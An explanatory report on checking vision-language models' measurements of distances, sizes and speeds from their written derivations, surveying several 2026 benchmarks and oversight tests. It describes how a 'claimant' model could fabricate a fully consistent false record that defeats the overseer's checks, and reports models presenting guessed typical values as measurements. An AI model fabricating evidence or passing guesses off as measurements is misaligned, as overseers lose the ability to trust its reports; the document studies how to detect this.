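Unclear end points can cause larger errors than bad pixel readings. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz (2026) used objects' true positions and sizes to calculate the answers to 401 questions about distances between objects in scanned rooms. Distances between the objects' centres differed from the benchmark's answers by 64 cm on average, compared with 8 cm for distances between their nearest surfaces, which the benchmark asks for.

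A speed needs to be given with the instant or interval it applies to. The braking car from the earlier example averages 54 km/h over 0.6 s. If it brakes evenly, it starts that interval at about 61 km/h and ends it at about 47 km/h, so all three numbers are correct answers to "How fast was the car going?"

The axis can also be unclear. When someone asks for the "width" of a car seen from the side, they may mean its left-to-right extent in the picture, which is the car's length. SceneRuler interprets the word this way.

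To avoid such confusion, SceneRuler uses ordinary code to convert each question into fixed fields for the quantity, the time or period, the unit, and whether the question asks for an average, a maximum or a value at the start or end. Another field records whether only the horizontal or vertical part counts. A claimant can fill in the same fields by hand.

### Which readings settle which claim

A record can be accurate and still not contain enough to support its claim. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) tested this with computer-rendered scenes of four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on flat ground. Each statement about a scene claims that one object is closer to the camera than another, is taller than another, touches another, is between two others, or fits through the gap between two others. Each relation has an obvious shortcut, such as comparing pixel widths to decide whether an object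 fits through a gap. Dan selected the statements so that the shortcut is right for exactly half of them.

In one scene, a pink cube spans 132 pixels and the gap between two objects spans 60. The cube looks wider because it is closer to the camera. Its real width is 1.12 units and the gap's is 1.85, so the cube fits. Shown only the picture, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it doesn't fit. When they were also given a scale map of the scene from above, all three answered that it does.

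Dan then wrote a program that reads only a text description of a scene and applies the definition of each relation. The table gives its accuracy on 120 statements per relation, where guessing would get 50%. An asterisk means the text lacked something the definition requires, so the program used a simple estimate. A dash means Dan didn't test that combination.

| Written input | Closer | Taller | Touching | Between | Fits |
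|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of the visible regions, in pixels | – | – | – | 72%* | – |
| Ground-contact points, in pixels | – | – | – | 94%* | – |
| Ground-contact points and a ground-plane homography | – | – | – | 100% | – |
| Full pixel measurements | 100%* | 50%* | 62%* | 94%* | 65%* |
| Full pixel measurements and camera depths | 100% | 69%* | 96%* | 100% | 97%* |
| Distances between surfaces | – | – | 100% | – | – |
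| Ground coordinates and sizes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full pixel measurements list each object's visible box, centre, ground-contact point and visible area, how much of it other objects hide, and the pixel distances between outlines. A reader can use them to work out which object is closer, because everything stands on the same flat ground and a closer object has a lower contact point in the image. The measurements aren't enough to work out which object is taller. Comparing heights in pixels is the shortcut for that relation, so it gives the right answer only half the time.

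Adding camera depths lets the program convert pixels to real lengths, which nearly settles whether objects touch or fit. Heights remain uncertain, probably because the cameras look down at the objects. From that angle, the top of a cube's outline is the far edge of its upper face, so the outline's height includes part of the cube's front-to-back length. A record for a height claim therefore needs more than a box and a camera depth. The cross-ratio method described earlier also uses the horizon and the vertical vanishing point.

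Dan also gave the full pixel measurements to the three models as text, without the image. Opus 5.5 judged 86.3% of the statements correctly from the text and 85.7% from the image alone. GPT-5.5 scored 81.5% and 78.5%, and Gemini scored 79.7% and 81.7%. An overseer with an exact written record can therefore do about as well on such questions as one with the picture. The program averaged 74% on the same text, so the models must have used more of the information than its simple estimates did. This means the low percentages with asterisks are not upper limits on what can be judged from the text.

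These measurements came from the software that generated the scenes, so they had no reading errors, but a claimant would have to read them from the image. When Dan asked Opus 5.5 only to measure, it placed the lowest edge within 2 pixels of its true position for 89% of 238 objects. Real photographs may be harder, since every object in these scenes has its own colour and stands on a plain grey ground.

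Choosing the right measurement can matter more than making it precisely. Dan gave the models an exact rule for "between": an object is between two others if, seen from either of them, it is within 10° of the line joining them on the ground. The models got 60% to 62% right using the centres of the visible regions, and 92% to 94% using the points where the objects touch the ground. If a claimant reports only a box around each object, the overseer may use the box's centre, which is the worse choice.

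Even with the ground-contact points, the models didn't convert the positions to ground coordinates before applying the rule. GPT-5.5's answers matched the angles in the picture on 99.2% of the statements, which works when those angles are similar to the ones on the ground. When Dan added the nine numbers of a ground-plane homography, which allow the conversion, Opus 5.5 reached 99.2% and GPT-5.5 100%, while Gemini stayed at 91.7%. If the claimant also writes out the converted coordinates, the overseer doesn't have to do the conversion.

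Words like "touching" need definitions too. Given exact coordinates, GPT-5.5 and Gemini recognised only 47% of the contacts hidden behind a third object, and may have treated a tiny gap in the numbers as a real one. Once the prompt defined touching as surfaces within 0.02 units of each other, they recognised 100% and 97%. Across all five relations, the three models scored 92.5% to 95.5% with coordinates alone and 99% to 100% with numerical definitions added.

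A complete record doesn't help every overseer. Dan also tested five weaker models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, and none exceeded 68% even when the image came with exact ground coordinates. Anyone choosing a model as the overseer should first check that it can do the geometry.

A claimant could also skip the pixel readings and write down ground positions judged by eye. Dan had the models do this, and their maps were too shallow. Relative to its width, a typical map from Opus 5.5 had 83% of the scene's true depth, one from Gemini had 63% and one from GPT-5.5 had 61%. Copying the contact points' positions in the picture straight onto a map also gives 61%.

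When Dan gave each model its own map back as text, its answers always matched those of the program reading the same map. The models therefore reasoned correctly from the positions, but the positions were wrong. An overseer who gets only ground coordinates can't tell whether the claimant calculated or guessed them, so the record should also include the contact pixels and the conversion.

### Records from measuring tools

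A VLM can also leave the measuring to other software, and the log of its requests is then the record. In Grange and Glantz's system, the small VLM Qwen3.5-4B names the objects and calls the tools. One tool finds a three-dimensional box around each object. Another uses the known camera positions to place the boxes in a common set of room coordinates. A third calculates the distance between their nearest surfaces, so the VLM does no arithmetic.

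One log lists the box centres of a television and a picture on a wall as (−2.96, 1.32, 0.78) and (0.36, 0.94, 0.79), in metres. From these it gives 3.34 m between the centres and 3.05 m between the surfaces. The true surface distance is 3.20 m.

An overseer can recalculate the 3.34 m from the coordinates, but not the 3.05 m, which also depends on the direction each box faces. The log includes the boxes' dimensions but not their directions. If both boxes stand upright, the same formula could give anything from 2.5 to 3.3 m. Adding one angle for each box would let the overseer check the result.

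Tools raised the VLM's average MRA (with tolerances from 50% to 5%) on the distance questions from 0.46 to 0.74. When Grange and Glantz replaced the detected boxes with the true ones and changed nothing else, the score rose to 0.94. A script that called the tools in the correct order, without the VLM, scored 0.97 with the true boxes. Most of the remaining error therefore came from the detected boxes, and the VLM's handling of the tools accounted for only 0.03.

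The score of 0.74 came from using the best detector, WildDet3D. Using two others gave scores of 0.26 and 0.32, both worse than using no tools. A version that combined 2D boxes with a metric depth model also scored 0.32, and one of its distances was wrong by more than 10 km. The logs from a bad detector look as orderly as those from a good one, so the record should name the detector and its known accuracy.

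Accuracy on one kind of claim doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. On claims about an object's longest dimension, WildDet3D raised the score only from 0.58 to 0.61, while the true boxes gave 0.97. Its estimate of the longest side was typically off by 14%. That error matters less for the distance between two objects several metres apart, which depends mostly on where their centres are.

The gains from the tools may be somewhat overstated. Grange and Glantz used the true boxes to choose the frame in which each object was most visible, which a real claimant couldn't do. The VLM without tools received all 16 frames, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of frame.

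On questions about direction, such as whether a dresser is to someone's left or right, the VLM called no tools in 23% of cases and answered from the frames. In one published example, it reasoned about where the furniture seemed to be and got the side wrong. This kind of failure is easy to spot because the log shows no tool calls.

### How SceneRuler marks what it can't measure

A tool returns a number even when the image doesn't contain enough information to fix it. SceneRuler is designed to reveal this. It processes each question in six steps:

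1. **Find the objects.** A VLM lists the objects that the question and the stated facts mention. Other software outlines each of them in every frame where it can track them.
2. **Write the structure.** From nine labelled frames, the VLM decides what shape each object has, what it rests on and which law governs its motion, such as rolling or free fall. It also links each stated fact to the quantity that the fact describes.
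3. **Label the numbers.** The software records whether each metric value comes from a stated fact, a convention, a typical size or the fit in the next step. The VLM's own estimates serve only as starting values.
4. **Fit the scene.** The software adjusts the unknown sizes, positions, speeds and camera settings until the reconstructed outlines match the observed ones in up to 36 frames per object. It keeps the stated facts fixed.
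5. **Test each quantity.** A size is undetermined if its uncertainty exceeds a quarter of its value or if the outlines don't constrain it. To test the overall scale, the software enlarges every length, speed and acceleration without an anchor by 1%. If the outlines and stated facts fit just as well as before, the scale is undetermined.
6. **Read out the answer.** The software calculates the requested quantity from the scene. If the scene doesn't fix that quantity, it leaves the read-out empty and records why.

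A VLM then gives a final answer in a separate step. It receives frames from the video and the reconstruction, and always returns a number. He et al. don't tell it whether the read-out is empty.

The earlier question about the two billiard balls shows why an overseer also needs the read-out. The fit put the balls 15.32 cm apart, with an uncertainty of 2.65 cm, and the final answer was 15.32 cm. But the scene didn't determine that distance, so the read-out was empty. An overseer who got only the number, even with its uncertainty, would take it for a measurement.

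On the 158 QuantiPhy questions, SceneRuler's final answers averaged an MRA of 0.709, compared with 0.624 for the strongest competitor, Gemini-4-Carbon answering directly from the video. SceneRuler averaged 0.781 on the 47 questions with a determined read-out and 0.679 on the other 111. Some types of question were both easier and more often determined, but adjusting for the four types removes only about 0.02 of the 0.10 gap. The "determined" mark therefore seems to give some information about accuracy, although the determined questions may also have been easier in other ways.

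The cutoff at a quarter is arbitrary, and 40 of the 111 read-outs were empty only because of it. In one, the software calculated a speed of 4.0 m/s with an uncertainty of 1.02 m/s, just over the limit. An overseer who sees both numbers can decide whether the measurement is good enough for the purpose, so the record should include them even when the read-out is empty.

### Does the reconstruction improve the answers?

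SceneRuler's lead over Gemini-4-Carbon can't be credited to the reconstruction alone, because the two use different VLMs. SceneRuler uses GPT-6.1 Sol, and He and colleagues never ran that model on the same questions without the reconstruction. Gemini-4-Carbon also returned no answer to 11 questions, which count as zero, and it averaged about 0.67 on the rest.

The published results suggest that GPT-6.1 Sol contributed a good deal. On 87 of the 158 questions, it either had no value from the reconstruction or gave an answer that differed from that value by more than 1%. Its answers to these questions averaged 0.69. Even on the 47 determined questions, its final answers scored higher than the read-outs, at 0.781 against 0.745. But GPT-6.1 Sol had the rest of the reconstruction each time, so these figures don't show how it would have done alone.

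Two similar systems did worse in the same test. One, *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), scored 0.423. It builds a detailed three-dimensional model of each object and takes the scale from a metric depth model, without using the stated facts. On 68 of the 158 questions, it failed to build a usable model of the relevant object and gave its VLM's direct answer instead.

The other system, Code as Worlds, scored 0.554 with the larger of its two models. According to *BWM-Forge* (2026), it proposes mechanisms from the video, writes them as a runnable program, and revises the program where the simulation differs from the observations. SceneRuler keeps its structure fixed after the fit and passes the mismatches along as evidence for the final answer.

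PhysMind includes the comparison that is missing for SceneRuler, testing the same VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, with and without the reconstruction. With the reconstruction, accuracy rose from 34% to 73% on multiple-choice questions about collisions in synthetic videos, and only from 52% to 60% on predictions of whether two objects would touch. A reconstruction can evidently help a VLM a lot, but these questions don't require measurements in metres or seconds, so the result may not carry over to QuantiPhy.

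A collision reveals only the ratio of two objects' masses, so the masses of objects that never collide can't be compared. If a question requires such a comparison, PhysMind fills in values from common sense or from objects that look similar. This may be reasonable for predicting a collision, but a record has to label these values as guesses.

### Where SceneRuler's answers went wrong

He and colleagues examined all 24 questions on which the final answer scored below 0.5 and assigned each to the earliest stage that went wrong.

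| Stage | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the objects | 2 | The outline of one traffic lane covered two lanes |
| Structure | 8 | The system fitted a single constant acceleration to an astronaut who turned around |
| Scale | 2 | The system took half-centimetre ruler marks for centimetres |
| Read-out | 6 | The question asked about a ball long after it had left the picture |
| Final answer | 2 | The VLM replaced a correct speed for a bird with a rough estimate of its own |
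| Doubtful benchmark answer | 4 | The official height of an opening is 10 m, but it looks about as tall as the 21 cm ball beside it |

The ruler error doubled every length in the scene. An overseer couldn't detect it from an entry such as "20 spaces of 1 cm", because the arithmetic that follows is correct. The entry should therefore state how the claimant knows the spacing. If it adds that the numerals 3 and 8 are ten spaces apart, the overseer can work out that each space is half a centimetre.

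The bird example shows why the record and the final number have to agree. The reconstruction had the right speed, but the VLM's answer didn't come from it. If a claimant's derivation leads to one number and the claimant states another, the derivation doesn't support the claim.

Structural errors were the most common, and the "determined" mark doesn't always catch them. In two of the eight cases, the read-out was determined and the final answer was within 1% of it but still badly wrong. He et al. acknowledge that their system can't detect a wrong structure that fits the outlines as well as the right one.

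For example, suppose a level camera with a focal length of 1000 pixels is 1.5 m above flat ground, and the bottom edge of a box appears 100 pixels below the horizon. A reconstruction that assumes the box rests on the ground puts it 15 m away. If the box instead hangs from a thin wire with its bottom edge half a metre above the ground, it is 10 m away, and every dimension of the box in the reconstruction is 50% too large. The outline in the image is the same in both cases, so the record needs separate evidence that the box rests on the ground, such as a shadow that meets its bottom edge.

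## Checking a derivation from its text alone

An overseer can test a record like the one for the 65 cm sign without the picture. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work. The first two need only a calculator, and a short program can run them on thousands of records.

### Arithmetic and units

The record gives the sign's width as 130 × 90 / 180 = 65 cm. The overseer repeats the calculation with the units included. Pixels times centimetres divided by pixels gives centimetres, which is a valid unit for a width. If the claimant had written 130 × 180 / 90, the result would be 260 square pixels per centimetre, which isn't a width.

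Some errors don't change the units. For example, swapping the two pixel spans gives 180 × 90 / 130 = 125 cm. A rough comparison catches this error. The sign spans fewer pixels than the door and is at the same depth, so it must be narrower than the door's 90 cm.

Speed and angle calculations can also contain unit errors. In the earlier example, the car covers 9 m in 18 frames. Leaving out the frame rate gives 0.5 m per frame, which isn't yet a speed. Dividing 15 m/s by 3.6 instead of multiplying gives 4.2 km/h. A calculator set to radians would put the GoFast object 4,916 m above the jet, although the camera pointed downwards.

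### Coordinates and spans

In a picture of 1920 × 1080 pixels, columns run from 0 to 1919 and rows from 0 to 1079. A position outside these limits is wrong or comes from another version of the picture. The overseer then subtracts the coordinates to confirm the spans, such as 540 − 410 = 130 for the sign. If the line slopes, the distance depends on both coordinates, so edges at (410, 322) and (540, 352) are about 133 pixels apart, not 130.

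Coordinates can also reveal mistakes that don't show in the spans. Suppose the claimant reads the sign's coordinates from the full picture and the door's from a half-size copy. The door then spans only 90 pixels, which doubles the sign's calculated width to 130 cm. Every position is inside the frame and every subtraction is correct. Even the door's proportions look right, because the copy shrinks width and height equally.

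But in the copy, the door spans columns 350 to 440 and rows 175 to 378. The sign's left edge, at (410, 322), falls inside that area, which is impossible for a sign on the wall beside the door. An overseer who received only "130 pixels" and "90 pixels" could not notice this.

### The reference's real size

When looking up the size of the reference object, it's better to search for the object than for the claimant's figure. A search for "football 70 cm" will find plenty of pages that seem to confirm the figure, but 70 cm is a football's circumference. If the claimant used it as the diameter, every length in the derivation is about three times too large.

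The overseer should also find out which part of the object the published size refers to. The architect's 90 cm may be the width of the door itself, while the claimant may have marked the outer edges of the frame. If the frame adds 5 cm on each side, the 180 pixels represent 100 cm and the sign is 72 cm wide. A record that states which edges were marked can prevent this mismatch.

### A second reference

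Suppose an A4 sheet hangs on the same wall and its 21 cm width spans 42 pixels. This gives the same scale as the door, 0.5 cm per pixel, and the same sign width, 65 cm. An error of one pixel at each edge of the sheet could put the result anywhere from 62 to 68 cm, so pixel error alone could explain a difference of 2 or 3 cm between the widths calculated from the two references.

If the sheet spans 52 pixels instead, it gives a width of 52 cm for the sign, and the disagreement is too large to come from reading errors of that size. The overseer then knows that a size, a span or an assumption about depth is wrong, but not which. For example, an A4 sheet would span about 52 pixels if it were taped to a post 4 m from the camera rather than to the wall at 5 m. A third reference can help show which of the first two is wrong.

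Agreement between references is less informative than it looks, because both calculations use the same span for the sign and assume the sign is on the wall. If it hangs in front of the wall, both calculations overestimate its width by the same amount.

### Linked quantities

When a record contains several measurements of one scene, geometry limits how they can combine. If two points are a distance $a$ apart horizontally and $b$ apart vertically, the direct distance between them is

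$$d = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

A lamp that is 1.8 m from a shelf horizontally and 1.2 m above it is 2.16 m away. A claimed direct distance of 2.0 m is 8% too short, which rough readings might explain. A claimed 1.7 m is impossible, since the direct distance can't be shorter than the horizontal one.

The triangle inequality limits the distances between any three points. If the centre of a door is 2 m from the centre of a sign and 3 m from the centre of a window, the centres of the sign and window must be between 1 and 5 m apart. If the derivation gives 6 m, at least one of the three distances is wrong.

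This rule applies to points and can fail for gaps between the edges of objects. If the gap from the sign to the door is 2 m, the door is 0.9 m wide and the gap from the door to the window is 3 m, the sign and the window are 5.9 m apart. That is more than the two gaps combined, even though every measurement is correct. The overseer needs to know how the claimant defined each distance before reporting a contradiction.

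More objects allow more checks. Suppose four bollards stand on flat ground. Bollards A and B are 3 m apart, B and C 4 m, C and D 3 m, D and A 4 m, and A and C 5 m. The distance from B to D must then be 5 m if B and D are on opposite sides of the line through A and C, or 1.4 m if they are on the same side. A claimed distance of 4 m would satisfy the triangle inequality in every triangle, but at least one bollard would have to be off the ground.

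In general, $n$ points have $n(n-1)/2$ distances between them. If the points are on flat ground, $2n-3$ suitably chosen distances determine the rest, apart from mirror-image alternatives like this one. Ten objects have 45 distances, and 17 can determine the layout, so up to 28 are left for testing.

Heights claimed for objects on the same flat ground in one image should all give the same camera height. For a level camera, rearranging the earlier height formula gives the camera's height as $C = Hy/h$, where $H$ is an object's real height, $h$ its span in pixels and $y$ the distance in pixels from the horizon down to its foot. In the street scene, the 2.03 m kiosk door and the 1.8 m man both give a camera height of 1.5 m. If the claimant adds a bollard 1.0 m high that spans 80 pixels, with its foot 90 pixels below the horizon, the formula gives 1.0 × 90 / 80 = 1.1 m. Either the bollard's claimed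 height or a reading is wrong, or the bollard doesn't stand on the same flat ground.

None of these geometric checks can detect a wrong overall scale. If every length in the record is 20% too long, the direct distances still match their parts, the triangles still close and every object still gives the same camera height, which is also 20% too large. Because the image has the same scale ambiguity, only an outside fact, such as the real size of the door or the real height of the camera, can reveal the error.

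### A false span that fits

Suppose the claimant reports that the sign spans 180 pixels instead of 130. The calculation becomes 180 × 90 / 180 = 90 cm, so the claimed width is 38% too large.

To match, the record gives the sign's right edge as column 590 instead of 540. That is inside the picture and still to the left of the door, which starts at column 700. The subtraction is correct and the door is 90 cm wide. The second reference, the A4 sheet, gives the same wrong answer, 180 × 0.5 = 90 cm, because it uses the same false span.

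Extra readings that depend on the same edge make the false span harder to fit in:

| Extra entry in the record | True value | Conflict if the claimant changes only the right edge |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the sign and the door | 160 pixels | Columns 590 and 700 are only 110 pixels apart |
| Column of a screw in the middle of the sign | 475 | The middle of 410 and 590 is 500 |
| Height of the sign, which the manufacturer makes twice as wide as it is high | 65 pixels | 180 / 65 is 2.8 instead of 2 |

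A claimant who misread the edge, or changed one number without thinking about the rest, would probably create at least one of these conflicts. The extra readings have to involve the sign, because ten more measurements of the door would make the scale more reliable but wouldn't test the sign's span.

A claimant who knows the checks can remove all the conflicts by changing the gap to 110 pixels, the screw's column to 500 and the sign's height to 90 pixels. A more thorough method is to imagine a sign 90 cm wide on that wall and use the pinhole relation to calculate where each point would appear. An honest claimant with a photograph of that scene would write the same record. Consistency checks can only reject records that no scene could produce, so they can't reject this one. Asking for more readings hardly helps, because a program can calculate a hundred as easily as three.

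Facts that the claimant doesn't know about are more useful. Suppose the architect's plan shows a narrow window in the wall between 20 and 70 cm from the door. The real sign ends 80 cm from the door and clears the window, but the false record puts that end at 55 cm, where the sign would cover 15 cm of the glass. An overseer who mentions the plan in advance loses this check, because the claimant can then invent readings that avoid the window.

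A model that has already guessed 90 cm may write down a span that leads to that figure, so the readings can fit together without any dishonesty on the claimant's part.

### Disagreement and the size of the error

When two answers about the same distance differ, the overseer can calculate a minimum error. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GaugeVLM*, prove this for answers from several camera views of an unchanged scene. The largest error is at least half the largest disagreement. Their measure of error combines direction and distance, but the same argument works in metres. For two estimates $a$ and $b$ of a true distance $t$,

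$$|a-b| \le |a-t| + |b-t|$$

so at least one of the two errors must be $|a-b|/2$ or more. If a model estimates 4 m from one view and 6 m from another, at least one answer is off by 1 m or more. If it estimates 4 m from both, the minimum error is zero, and the true distance could be 4 m or 10 m.

Agreement and accuracy differed widely in some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. SD-VLM, which specialises in spatial measurement, gave a constant output on their benchmark, so it scored 100% for constancy across views but 0% for accuracy on pairs of images. Kimi-K2.6, a much larger general model, scored only 46% for constancy but 69% for accuracy.

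### Stable answers that are wrong

Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, studied the same problem with distances in metres. They selected 176 pairs of objects or regions from 80 indoor and outdoor scenes, each visible in 2 to 10 views, and asked for each pair's distance in every view. Since the true distance stays the same, a model that measures well should give stable answers, but so would a model that answers "2 metres" whatever the picture shows.

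So they also counted how often each model gave its most common answer across all 1,308 questions. The table includes two systems built to measure depth (ZoeDepth and DepthLM) and four small open VLMs.

| Model | Share of its most common answer | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 1% | 4.6 m |
| DepthLM | 4% | 5.8 m |
| InternVL3-8B | 19% | 6.2 m |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 30% | 6.4 m |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40% | 6.4 m |
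| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 56% | 7.8 m |

The models that repeated answers most often also had the largest errors. LLaVA gave the same value for more than half of the questions, although the pairs were at many different distances. Long outdoor distances account for much of the average error. On real indoor scenes, MiniCPM-V-4.5 was off by only 0.58 m on average.

The share of repeated answers is an imperfect measure of whether a model ignores the picture. VLMs tend to round to values such as 2 m, whereas a depth model calculates a slightly different decimal each time, so some of the gap between them may come from rounding. Bhat and Yamasaki also compared Qwen2-VL-7B's internal activity for 512 pairs of views on which it gave the same distance, and found that the activity changed noticeably between the views. Repeating the answer isn't a fault in itself, since the correct distance wouldn't change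 either, but the large errors are the reason to distrust the model's consistency.

### Strong models rarely contradict themselves

Newer models produce fewer contradictions for the overseer to find. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let 23 VLMs explore scanned indoor scenes. Each model started from one photograph, moved through real photographs of the rooms for up to 40 steps, and then answered several questions in one reply. Some groups of questions asked for two distances and which was larger.

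Six commercial models contradicted their own estimates in at most 2.9% of the groups they answered in full. Claude Opus 5.5 and three GPT-6 models never did. But only about 70% of Opus's distances were within 25% of the true value, so many of its answers were consistent but wrong. The check works better on weak models. InternVL3.5-8B contradicted itself in 50% of the groups, about as often as it would have by guessing which distance was larger.

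This consistency test was easy because a model could compare the two numbers it was about to write. In another set of linked questions, a model had to say where something would be relative to a person standing at one object and facing another, and then answer again with the two objects swapped. Answering both consistently requires some geometry, and the commercial models contradicted themselves in 10% to 37% of these groups. An overseer will learn more from linked questions like these than from ones the claimant can reconcile by comparing two numbers.

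The distances also had a shared error, with the typical estimate too short for 20 of the 23 models. Even when Liu and colleagues showed Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol all the views they needed, their median estimates were about 95% of the true distance. If all the distances in a scene are 5% too short, the geometric checks can't detect it.

How much an overseer learns from a passed check depends on how often bad distances fail it. Suppose 70% of a claimant's distances are good enough and these always pass. If half of the bad ones fail, the share of good distances among those that pass rises to 0.70 / 0.85 = 82%. If only 3% of the bad ones fail, it rises to just 71%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from a pass. A failed check is informative in both cases, because at least one of the linked answers must be wrong.

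### Consistency as a filter and as a training goal

Agreement between answers is some evidence of accuracy, and two research groups have used it to improve models. *Geometry-Aware Test-Time Learning for Quantitative Spatial Reasoning* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a filter. The method prompts a VLM separately for the direct, horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, calculates the direct distance from the other two, and compares the result with the model's own answer. If the two differ by less than 20%, the method adjusts the model towards the calculated value. Two further filters test whether an object's proportions stay the same across equivalent questions, and whether rewording a question changes the answer.

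For example, a model might answer that two objects are 1.2 m apart horizontally, 0.6 m vertically and 1.5 m directly. The horizontal and vertical distances give a direct distance of 1.34 m, so the model's direct answer is 12% off and passes. A direct answer of 2.0 m would be 49% off and fail. But if the objects are actually twice as far apart in every direction, the first set of answers still passes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scale comes from the model and that geometry only relates the quantities to each other.

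The method raised the number of answers within 25% of the truth from 68 to 79 for the small model Qwen3-VL-4B on the 170 room-scan questions of Q-Spatial Bench. The number was 74 without the filter and 73 with a tolerance of 40% instead of 20%. Consistent answers therefore seem somewhat better for training, but the filter added only five answers within 25% of the truth, and the 20% tolerance was the best of several that Zhang and colleagues tried on these same questions.

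Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, made consistency the goal of training. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture and an altered version, and rewarded it when its two answers were related in the way the alteration required. For example, if the picture is mirrored, the answer to "Is the chair left of the desk?" has to change. On four kinds of true-or-false question about indoor scenes, the untrained model averaged 63.4%. Training on consistency raised this to 76.8%, close to the 79.6% achieved by training on correct answers.

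For distances in metres, training on consistency gave a score of 39.1%, compared with 41.4% for training on correct answers. An answer that is 25% off scores 75%, and one that is off by 100% or more scores zero. The average error was therefore about 60% with both kinds of training, counting errors above 100% as 100%. Training on consistency worked almost as well as training on correct answers, but neither version of the model estimated distances reliably.

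The distance training also had a weakness that the left-and-right questions avoid. Mirroring, cropping, changing the colours and rewording all leave a distance unchanged, so the reward depended only on whether the two answers matched. A model that always answered "2 metres" would have earned the full reward. The higher scores on true-or-false questions suggest that the training brought out some ability the model already had. But a claimant trained to match its own answers will probably also contradict itself less often when it is wrong, so the overseer can catch fewer errors from the text.

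## Testing whether a number was measured or guessed

A derivation can pass every check on its text even if the claimant never measured anything. Most cars are about 1.8 m wide, most doors are about 2 m high, and American pool balls are 5.72 cm across. A model that has learned these values can give a plausible size from the object's name alone. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that questions about an object's size in real units draw on common knowledge.

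Such guesses can get high accuracy scores. If the cars in a test are 1.7 to 1.95 m wide, the answer "1.8 m" is never more than 8% off, so its MRA is always at least 0.9 when the tolerances range from 90% to 5%. Speeds vary much more, but a guess of 50 km/h still scores 0.4 when the car is doing 100 km/h.

Models can also guess from familiar physics. Li and colleagues made an animation in which a basketball accelerates at only about 1 m/s². They gave ChatGPT-5.1 the ball's diameter and asked for its acceleration and its speed at 1.5 s. It answered 9.8 m/s² and 14.7 m/s. Since 9.8 × 1.5 = 14.7, an overseer who checked the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. But the model's reasoning contained no pixel readings, and both answers scored zero.

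Without seeing the video, an overseer who can query the model can test for guessing by changing the model's input and comparing its answers.

### Withholding the video

The overseer asks a question with and without the video, keeping the wording and any stated facts the same. Each version needs a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it.

Li and colleagues give an example with a yellow car whose length they stated as 5.67 m. Given the video, ChatGPT-5.1 used image-processing tools to measure the car as 135 pixels long and 58 pixels wide, then calculated a width of 58 / 135 × 5.67 = 2.44 m. Without the video, it still gave a fairly accurate width, but its answer for the car's speed, 12 m/s, was far off.

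If the answers with and without the video are about the same, the number may be a guess, or the object may be of typical size. A car's width is therefore a poor choice for this test, because even a proper measurement would probably be close to a guess. Speed is better because the words "yellow car" don't reveal how fast the car was going.

If the answers differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the video affected the number. Li and colleagues saw substantial variation when they repeated identical questions, so the overseer should ask each version several times.

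### Changing the stated fact

Suppose the overseer tells the model that a pool ball is 5.72 cm across and asks how far it rolls. If the ball spans 40 pixels and rolls 800 pixels, the answer is 800 × 5.72 / 40 = 114 cm. The overseer then asks again in a new conversation, but gives the diameter as 57.2 cm. A model that calculates from the pixel readings and the stated diameter should now answer 11.4 m. Every other length, speed or acceleration based on the diameter should also be ten times larger, while times and proportions should stay the same.

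Combining this altered-fact test with the withheld-video test helps to identify where a number came from:

| Answer without the video | Answer with the fact multiplied by ten | Likely source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | A typical value |
| About the same | Ten times larger | The stated fact and a typical ratio |
| Different | About the same | The video, with a scale from typical sizes |
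| Different | Ten times larger | The video and the stated fact |

For example, a model that always estimates a car's width as 40% of its stated length will pass the altered-fact test without using the video.

A number can depend on both the video and the fact and still be wrong. Using the false span of 180 pixels from the earlier example, the claimant reports that the 65 cm sign is 90 cm wide. If the overseer doubles the door's stated width, the answer correctly doubles to 180 cm, but it is still 38% too large.

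A capable model can fail a test because the stated fact is absurd. When Li and colleagues multiplied the yellow car's stated length by 1,000, ChatGPT-5.1 flagged 5,670 m as implausible for a car. It then estimated the width from typical car proportions, without using the stated length or the video. A careful person might reject that length too, so this failure doesn't prove that the model would ignore a believable one.

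The overseer can avoid the problem by using two plausible values, such as 4 m and 5 m for the length of a car. The expected change is then only 25%, which random variation could hide. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 10%, asking each version eight times reduces the standard error of the difference to about 5%, which is small enough to tell a 25% rise from no change.

The altered-fact test doesn't work for proportions because they don't need a scale anchor. For those, the overseer has to rely on withholding or changing the video.

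### QuantiPhy's results

Li and colleagues ran both tests in December 2025 on QuantiPhy, their benchmark of 3,355 questions on 569 videos. They rendered some of the videos in the animation program Blender, filmed others in a laboratory with depth cameras, and took the rest from the internet. Most of the videos last two or three seconds, and the camera never moves.

Each question gives an object's size, speed or acceleration, then asks for another quantity, either for that object or for a different one.

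ChatGPT-5.1 had the highest average MRA of the 21 models tested, 53.1 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 49.6. People who answered questions on 18 videos averaged 55.6. They judged by eye, so a program with exact pixel positions could in principle do much better.

In the 2026 comparison by He and colleagues, the newer Gemini-4-Carbon scored 62.4 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.1. That comparison used only 158 questions and counted missing answers as zero. Li and colleagues averaged only the valid answers, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Overall scores also don't measure how much a model relied on the video.

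Li and colleagues tested for guessing with 161 questions about motion at constant depth. In the altered-fact test, they multiplied the stated fact and the correct answer by the same factor, which ranged from 0.001 to 700. The table gives the MRA of eight models in these tests and in a separate step-by-step experiment. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Model | Video and fact | Fact only | Video and altered fact | Step by step |
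|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
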